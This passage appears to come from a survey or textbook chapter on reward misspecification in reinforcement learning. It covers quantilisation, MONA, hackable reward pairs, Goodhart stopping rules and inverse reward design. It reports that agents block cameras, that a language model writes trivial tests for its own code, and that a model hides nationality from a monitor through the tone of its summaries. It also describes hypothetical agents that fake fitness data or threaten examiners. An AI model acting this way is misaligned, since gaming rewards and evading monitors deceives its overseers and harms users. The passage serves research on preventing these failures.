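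1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and the other squares gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal square | 2 goal squares | 4 goal squares |
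|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with more random choices (softmax) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square, where its observed reward averaged about 0.92. Quantilising agents did much better on average, but individual runs varied greatly because an agent that happened to choose the corrupt square stayed there. The theory's recommended threshold for this grid, 0.8, did worst when there was only one goal square. The theory assumes that high rewards are common, but most squares in this grid give 0.1.

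The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the theory to agents that have to infer the state from what they observe and may be able to change their own reward functions by acting on the world.

In a later test environment, from *Parenting* (2019), an agent waters the plants in a garden. Dry plants are yellow and turn green when watered, and each plant has a 5% chance of drying out at every step. If the agent steps into a bucket of water, the whole garden looks green. An agent rewarded for the number of green squares therefore has an incentive to step into the bucket.

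The proposed solution is to have a human "parent" compare clips of the agent's behaviour, on the assumption that the parent will never prefer a clip in which the agent steps into the bucket. This assumption is reasonable when the bucket is in plain view, but OpenAI's robot fooled people who were also comparing clips. The parent has the advantage of seeing how the garden turned green, which a reward based on the plants' colour doesn't measure.

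## When to reward actions

A state reward requires some way to measure the state, and a simple robot may not have one. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran Sarsa, the method that trained the simulated bicycle, on board a robot built from a Lego kit. The robot's task was to follow a marked path, and it earned reward for staying on the path. It learned to drive along the straight stretch at the start, back up and drive along it again, instead of following the path around its bends. Its only moves were forward, left and right, which had seemed to rule this out, but it could zig-zag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of moves.

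This robot was exploiting a state reward, because being on the path is a state of the world. Rewarding its position along the path could have removed the loop, but the robot's sensors were too limited for that. Vamplew instead added a reward for moving forward, which requires only a record of the robot's own commands.

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for every step on the path, and backing up takes four steps for each forward move it undoes. Looping back and forth then earns 1 point per step, the same as following the path, with no risk of losing the path at a bend. If each forward move earns an extra half point, looping earns 1.1 points per step, while a robot that follows the path and moves forward on four steps out of five earns 1.4. But if the extra reward were more than 5 points, the robot would earn more by driving straight ahead and leaving the path for good.

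### Two ways into an office

Better sensors don't help if the designer cares how the agent reaches a state and the state doesn't record it. Suppose the delivery robot can enter the office either by knocking first or by barging in. Each is a single action, and both take the robot from the corridor to the office with the parcel aboard. If the reward depends only on the state the robot reaches, the two actions have the same value:

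Q(corridor, knock) = Q(corridor, barge in) = R(office) + γV(office)

No choice of R(s) can make the robot prefer to knock. R(s, a) can, by charging a point for barging in.

The designer could also add the robot's last action to the state so that R(s) can penalize barging in, but this is still an action reward written in different notation.

If the only objection to a robot barging into an office is that it startles the person inside, the designer can instead penalise startling people and let the robot find its own way to avoid it. Rewarding the robot for knocking is then a substitute to use when it can't detect whether someone was startled. Sometimes the objection is to the act itself, as when a taxi runs a red light on an empty street.

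Whether a designer needs to reward actions therefore depends partly on what the state includes, but including more makes learning harder. With four possible actions, recording the last one multiplies the number of states by up to 4, and recording the last ten multiplies it by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table has to learn a separate value for each state.

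### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even rewards that depend on actions can't express every task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that can depend on the state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible runs. For each definition, they proved that some tasks have no suitable reward function of this kind.

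One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. For instance, suppose a robot goes back and forth between rooms A and B. On each visit, it leaves the lamp in that room on or off. The owner wants exactly one lamp on and doesn't care which. The state records only which room the robot is in.

Let a₁ and a₀ be the rewards for leaving the lamp in room A on and off, and b₁ and b₀ the same for room B. Ignoring discounting, the robot earns the following on each round:

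| Lamp in A | Lamp in B | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | a₁ + b₀ |
| Off | On | Yes | a₀ + b₁ |
| On | On | No | a₁ + b₁ |
| Off | Off | No | a₀ + b₀ |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a₁ + a₀ + b₁ + b₀, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than each unacceptable one. If the two acceptable policies tie for the highest reward, all four policies tie. The same argument applies with discounting, which only multiplies b₁ and b₀ by γ.

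A reward on the room alone would be even less useful, because the robot visits the two rooms equally often under every policy. An action reward can at least single out one acceptable policy, for example by giving a point for leaving the lamp on in A and for leaving it off in B. A designer can make any single policy optimal by rewarding the action it takes in each state. But this requires knowing a good policy in advance, and it rules out other equally good policies.

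The owner can avoid choosing between the lamps by enlarging the state to include both. The robot can then earn a point for every step on which exactly one lamp is on. An ordinary state reward can therefore express a rule that seemed to be about behaviour.

Another task from Abel and colleagues is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the robot's position. If always going left and always going up both earn the most reward possible from every square, then either move is best on any square, so a robot that alternates between them does equally well. To reward keeping to one direction, the designer has to add the previous move to the state.

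Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no Markov reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. Two environments can each have a suitable reward function for the same task even though no single function works in both.

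### Reward by approval

In these examples the designer could trust the reward. A different reason to reward actions arises when an agent can corrupt the measurement of a state, as the robot does when it covers its camera. An overseer can judge each action by how useful it is likely to be, without waiting for a result that the agent might have falsified. Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents" of this kind in 2014.

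Approval alone isn't enough, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that come later. An agent could still learn to give up a little approval now in order to corrupt a larger reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed that incentive. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

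r(s, a) + γV(s′), averaged over the possible next states s′.

A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent is trained to optimize only one step ahead, so any longer-term planning has to come from the overseer.

One of the tests, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in, so an agent that behaves as intended delivers one box. But the agent can first block the camera's view with a box and then deliver both.

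Suppose the honest route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The honest route earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 points, and the other earns 2 − 0.20 = 1.80. Ordinary training passes some of the second box's reward back to the move that blocked the camera. Under MONA, that move earns only −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of it.

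Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final figures from the experiment's public data for agents trained with PPO. With ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that always used the trick, and it unlearned the trick, so MONA does more than keep agents from discovering it.

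### Two tests with a language model

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The reward was mainly the share of those tests that the program passed.

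After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, MONA produced lower scores on the model's own tests but better scores on a separate set of high-quality tests.

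The starting point was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the second test, the model first rewrote a loan application as a summary without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based only on that summary. The researchers made up the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

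The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, even though a monitor that penalised references to nationality found almost none. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant earned $355 a year more than she spent, and the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. Changing the nationalities greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but did not affect the MONA model's score, which was close to 0.4.

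Training against the monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

These are good comparisons because both methods used the same rewards at both steps and differed only in whether the second step's reward influenced what the model learned about the first. Simply adding rewards for individual steps, as many developers of reasoning models do, would not have prevented either problem. However, the researchers designed all three tasks to contain a known trick, and they intend the method for tasks with many more than two steps.

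### Approval that depends on results

An overseer can become less reliable if it checks its predictions against results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Having the model look only one step ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval already included the effect of the trick.

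Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Under a looser rule, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. The overseer could also use a prediction market, but traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The method that depends most on outcomes is to wait for the real outcome and calculate approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

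In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the trick. Approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

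This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results came from a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. With more training, the agents might have learned to do the task or to collect reward without doing it.

### The cost of approval

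In theory, approval doesn't have to limit performance. If the overseer's approval equals the best return the agent can get from the next state, the agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead, as it could in the four-state row when the potentials were V*. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the return a human expert would get from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it is free at every step to choose a better action than the expert's.

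But "best" here means best according to the assigned reward. In Camera Dropbox, such a perfect overseer would approve of blocking the camera, because that earns the most points. MONA is safer only when the overseer misses such plans or disapproves of them. An overseer will also miss some very good plans. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA.

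MONA still can't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The agent also has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. And MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid tricks that take several steps, since the first step might earn approval for some other reason.

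In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first and saw MONA as a tool for more capable systems whose tricks people could not detect. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. If developers train an agent against an imperfect monitor in the ordinary way, it may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour. For example, an agent that earns money by sending out malicious code could learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it.

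### Rewards from measured consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for basing rewards on consequences in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. The rewards would come from "grounded" signals, which the agent's environment supplies, such as costs, error rates, exam results, energy consumption and measures of health.

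Silver and Sutton accept that pursuing a single signal doesn't appear to give users enough control. They suggest that a neural network could combine signals according to each user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for someone learning Spanish. The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning from measured results.

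In reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that a capable agent would exploit every one of these signals. It could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker counted three steps a second, it would record about 259,000 steps a day. The agent could also drug the user to make them sleep longer, or bribe or threaten the Spanish examiner.

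Byrnes thinks user feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate people into giving good ratings. Letting the network choose among many combinations of signals doesn't help either if every combination rewards dangerous behaviour. Developers can currently switch off an agent that misbehaves, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but not with an agent capable enough to foresee the correction and plan around it.

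Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research. But he thought an agent that responded to human distress could be safer than one with a fixed goal. If an agent told to make paperclips began to upset people by making too many, their distress would change its reward before it did much more harm. This assumes that the agent doesn't interfere with the signs of distress, an assumption Byrnes disputes.

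Byrnes also concedes that powerful AI will probably learn mainly from experience and need long-term goals, and he considers MONA too limiting for that reason. Rewarding an agent only for a user's fitness over the next hour might remove its motive to seize control, but it would also remove its ability to make good long-term plans. Byrnes says that neither he nor anyone else has a reward function that would make an agent with long-term goals safe, though he thinks one probably exists.

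Both camps therefore expect approval to rule out some of an agent's best strategies. Whether approval is still worth using depends on how easily the agent can falsify the result. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so an overseer who rejected Move 37 would have given up a good move for no gain in safety. A fitness tracker's step count is much easier to fake, and an overseer who saw the agent take the tracker off the user's wrist could object before the count began to rise.

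## When more assigned reward means less of what was intended

A reward can go wrong through a loop, a badly chosen property or a faulty sensor. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set these causes aside and concluded that a designer can almost never be sure that raising the assigned reward won't lower the intended one.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

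Their definition compares two reward functions over a set of policies. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the second. The pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of reward functions is *unhackable* if no switch from one policy to another raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other. A switch that raises one return and leaves the other unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

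In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. Suppose the assigned reward gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the bedroom or kitchen. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its assigned reward rises from 0 to 1 while its intended reward falls from 2 to 1, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

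A reward of 1 point each for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Any change in behavior that raises this reward gains at least 1 point in the first two rooms and loses at most 1 point in the kitchen.

Rounding the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points to the owner, a reward of 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, but the owner would prefer the clean kitchen because it is worth 3 points and the other two rooms are worth 2.5 together.

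### Why almost every pair is hackable

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the reward that ignores the kitchen is no longer safe.

| Policy | Chance of cleaning attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Assigned return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Switching from A to B gains a tenth of a point of assigned reward and loses nine tenths of a point of intended reward.

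The general argument starts from the fact that every return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a), summed over all states and actions

F(s, a) is the *visit count*, the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the percentages in the table. The return is a linear function of the visit counts, with the rewards as weights.

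One can picture each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction that raises its return fastest. If the two arrows point in different directions, some change in the visit counts raises the assigned return and lowers the intended one. Scaling both arrows to length 1 and subtracting the intended arrow from the assigned one gives such a change. For the rewards in the table, the result is (0.13, 0.13, −0.58), which means cleaning the attic and bedroom a little more often and the kitchen much less. A small change of this kind is always possible for a policy that takes every action with nonzero probability.

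Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two cases:

- at least one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or
- the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The second case, which the paper's abstract leaves out, covers harmless differences between rewards. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: multiplying the reward by a positive number, adding a potential-based bonus, or moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward.

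Neither case gives the designer a useful simplification. A reward that gives every policy the same return leaves the agent nothing to learn from, and one that ranks every policy correctly is as hard to find as the intended reward. Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem still holds for policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that choose one action nearly all the time.

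This result doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random. Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward then has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, two rewards must agree, disagree or tie, and a tie means one of them gives both policies the same return.

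The same paper extends the theorem to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Even with the right reward, an inaccurate model will rank some policies in the wrong order, apart from the same two exceptions. The errors stay small if the agent doesn't look too far ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total. The model and the real environment can't disagree about two policies by more than ε points each if

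1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the right-hand side is 11, so γ can be at most about 0.91.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if training would never find the policies on which they disagree. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that its reward gives no credit for that. Only experiments can measure how often hacking happens, since the theorem shows only that it is nearly always possible.

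### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Earlier in 2022, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested nine proxies in four simulated environments. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows whether the intended reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

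| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Intended reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
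| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway among simulated human drivers and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. For example, if 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second while one stands still, the average speed is 28.5. If merging slows all 20 cars to 27, the average is lower, even though every car can continue its journey.

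In the COVID-19 simulation, the larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the larger network also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, and the proxy did not include the political damage.

The glucose agent gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. Its proxy reward was based on the patient's health risk, while the intended reward was based on the cost of treating a patient with little money. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, an emergency hospital visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose.

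Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, the intended reward rose and then fell as training continued. In traffic, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the intended reward.

These failures occurred even though the proxy and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including for the fully trained agents. The results of smaller networks also gave little warning of a sudden drop in intended reward. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

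### When to stop training

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the intended reward often rises before it falls. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good when people make it a target.

Suppose a robot can spend each step cleaning the attic, cleaning the kitchen or doing nothing. The intended reward is 1 point per step in the attic and 3 in the kitchen, but the assigned reward is 2 in the attic and 1 in the kitchen. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training changes its visit counts in whatever direction raises the assigned reward fastest.

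| Stage of training | Idle | Attic | Kitchen | Assigned reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot replaces idle time with work in the attic, which increases both rewards. Once it has no idle time left, it can gain more assigned reward only by taking time from the kitchen. In general, once training reaches a limit on what the agent can do, further gains in assigned reward require trade-offs that may reduce the intended reward.

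The gain in assigned reward also slows down at each limit, and the researchers use this as a signal to stop. They measure the gain per unit of change in the visit counts and stop when it falls below

‖R‖ sin θ

Here ‖R‖ is the length of the assigned reward's arrow, ignoring any part that affects all policies equally. θ is the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the assigned and intended rewards. In the example the angle is about 71 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. The gain drops from 1.41 in the first stage to 0.71 in the second, which is below the threshold, so training stops when the intended reward is at its peak.

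Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the stopping rule, the intended reward fell after its peak in 19.3% of experiments. The drops were less severe for agents that looked less far ahead. The rule prevented every drop, but because it stops training as soon as any intended reward within the angle θ could fall, it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle.

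### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* bases its definition of reward hacking on this. It requires the assigned and intended rewards to be positively correlated over the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy earns less intended reward than the base policy.

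This standard is weaker than Skalse and colleagues' definition because it allows a few wrongly ranked policies, as long as the trained agent still improves on the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a proxy corrected with feedback can meet this standard.

*Correlated Proxies* also proposes to prevent hacking by subtracting, during training, a penalty that grows as the agent's visit counts move away from those of the base policy. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs in four environments. In one of them, a tomato-watering robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

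| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, health is the goal and cost is the proxy, whereas Pan and colleagues used cost as the goal and health as the proxy. The "intended" reward in such experiments is just whichever reward the researchers withhold from the agent.

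A more common penalty compares the agent's choice of action in each state with the base policy's choice. In the glucose task, training with this penalty didn't improve on the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but over many steps it can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the agent reaches can detect this.

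These results are favourable because, as in the tests of the side-effect penalty, the researchers used the intended reward to pick the best penalty strength. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent for the worst intended reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. Compared with the base policy, the intended reward changes by at least

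r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

Here p is the gain in the assigned reward, and both changes are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's visit counts are from the base policy's.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent has gained one standard deviation of assigned reward. If χ² = 2, its intended reward has risen by at least 0.2. If the agent moved much farther from the base policy for the same gain, so that χ² = 10, its intended reward could have fallen by as much as 1.0.

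Liu and colleagues' method got better worst-case results than the earlier one, but it depends on a correlation that the designer has to guess. They tried several values and settled on a range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they note that nobody has a principled way to choose. The formula also can't protect an agent in states that the base policy never visits, because the correlation there is unknown.

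### When a different reward works better

A gap between the two rewards can also help the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe work by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2010) in which a designer has a measure of success, a range of environments and a set of rewards to choose from. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to score highest on the measure of success. If the agent has limited abilities, that reward may differ from the measure itself.

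Short-sightedness is one such limit. At γ = 0.9, the delivery robot would choose a single point now over a 100-point delivery 50 steps away. If the designer raises the delivery reward to 1,000 points, a delivery at that distance is worth about 5 points to the robot, so it sets out.

The exaggerated reward suits only a short-sighted robot. If an engineer later raises γ to 0.99, the distant delivery will be worth about 605 points to the robot. It will then refuse a nearby job worth 300 points to make a delivery that the designer values at 100. With the original reward, it would have correctly chosen the 300-point job.

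David Ackley and Michael Littman saw a reward fail in this way in a simulation of evolution. Shah (2020) quotes the account from Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* in a review of the same name. Simulated creatures moved around a landscape with food, predators and trees. Each inherited a reward function, learned during its life to collect as much of that reward as it could, and passed the function to its offspring with random changes.

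After seven million time steps, most successful creatures had fairly sensible rewards, with some odd gaps. Some liked food only when it lay to the north. When the researchers filled these gaps, the creatures became so good at eating that they ate themselves to death.

Many creatures also inherited a liking for trees, which gave them somewhere to hide from predators. As they got better at collecting this reward, they stopped leaving the trees, ran out of food and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". The liking for trees helped the creatures only while they were not too good at satisfying it.

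The creatures starved after reaching reproductive age, so evolution didn't remove the problem. The reward worked well by the simulation's measure of success, which was leaving descendants, but a designer who wanted the creatures to stay alive would have judged it differently.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017 to deal with a different limit, the designer's fallibility. The agent assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the setting she had in mind, then infers which intended rewards would have made that choice likely.

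The method describes a reward by a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as dirt, grass or lava. Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote and w a candidate for the weights she intended. The agent works out how it would behave in the training setting if it followed w̃, and counts how often it would meet each feature. With φ̃ as the list of those counts, the model is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

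β measures how good the agent thinks the designer is at writing rewards. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each candidate w.

In the example of Alice's robot, the training setting has no lava, so the count for lava is zero and the weight on lava has no effect on w·φ̃. The evidence is equally consistent with a large penalty for lava and a large bonus, so the robot treats Alice's preference about lava as unknown.

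Uncertainty alone won't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would drive through the lava to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the weights it considers plausible.

In a grid world called Lavaland, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of the test map was lava. In one version of the experiment, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally might drive to the lava, while a cautious robot went to a place that both sensors identified as the target.

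In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. Robots that used inverse reward design still entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

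The robot's caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar square that held a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. They also note that their model treats mistakes in writing rewards as random, although people may make systematic ones.

A more basic limit is that the method assumes the reward worked in the training setting. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps this assumption. If OpenAI had applied the method to its racing boat, with the original course as the training setting, the method would have treated circling in the lagoon as evidence of what the designers wanted.

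### Whether trained agents seek reward

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the common view that a trained agent tries to maximize its reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent that has learned to take out the trash may therefore want the trash taken out, rather than the reward. Such an agent may have no reason to press a button that delivers reward directly. Turner concluded that designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximize and instead study what an agent learns from a given reward.

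Paul Christiano agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but he still expected capable systems to seek reward. A system that understands the world well will usually earn more reward by doing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training should favour seeking reward over time.

The agent's goals depend a lot on what it tries during training. If doing the task and getting reward always go together in its early experience, it could come to want either or both, and it is hard to predict which. An agent that wants to do the task might avoid the button to keep its goals from changing, as a person might refuse an addictive drug. But if the reward doesn't match the task closely, the agent will keep meeting cases where it gets more reward by seeking reward than by doing the task, and training will push it that way.

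Other researchers thought the point was less new than Turner suggested. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues had written that nobody knows how to produce an agent that really optimizes a specified reward. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "the agent's goal" to mean both what the training algorithm selects for and what the trained policy pursues.

The theorem about hackable pairs concerns only what training selects, so it holds regardless of what the trained agent wants. The Q*bert agents never received a reward while they played, yet training selected one that exploited the game's score. Turner's objection matters more for situations that never came up in training, such as an agent's first chance to tamper with its reward sensor.

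## How people write reward functions and how to check them

Designers sometimes write rewards that they would reject if they worked out the consequences. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They studied 10 of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing one of the others is a warning.

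| Check | What to look for | Result or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for behaviour instead of outcomes, with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A run that everyone prefers but that has a lower return | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to a parked car |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good | All 9 rewards accepted more crashes than drunk teenagers have |
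| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Cars stayed in the middle of a race track instead of taking the fastest line |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward ignores | Passenger comfort |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| Trial and error | A reward adjusted until one agent performs well | All 8 teams that described their process |
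| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, step length or end conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

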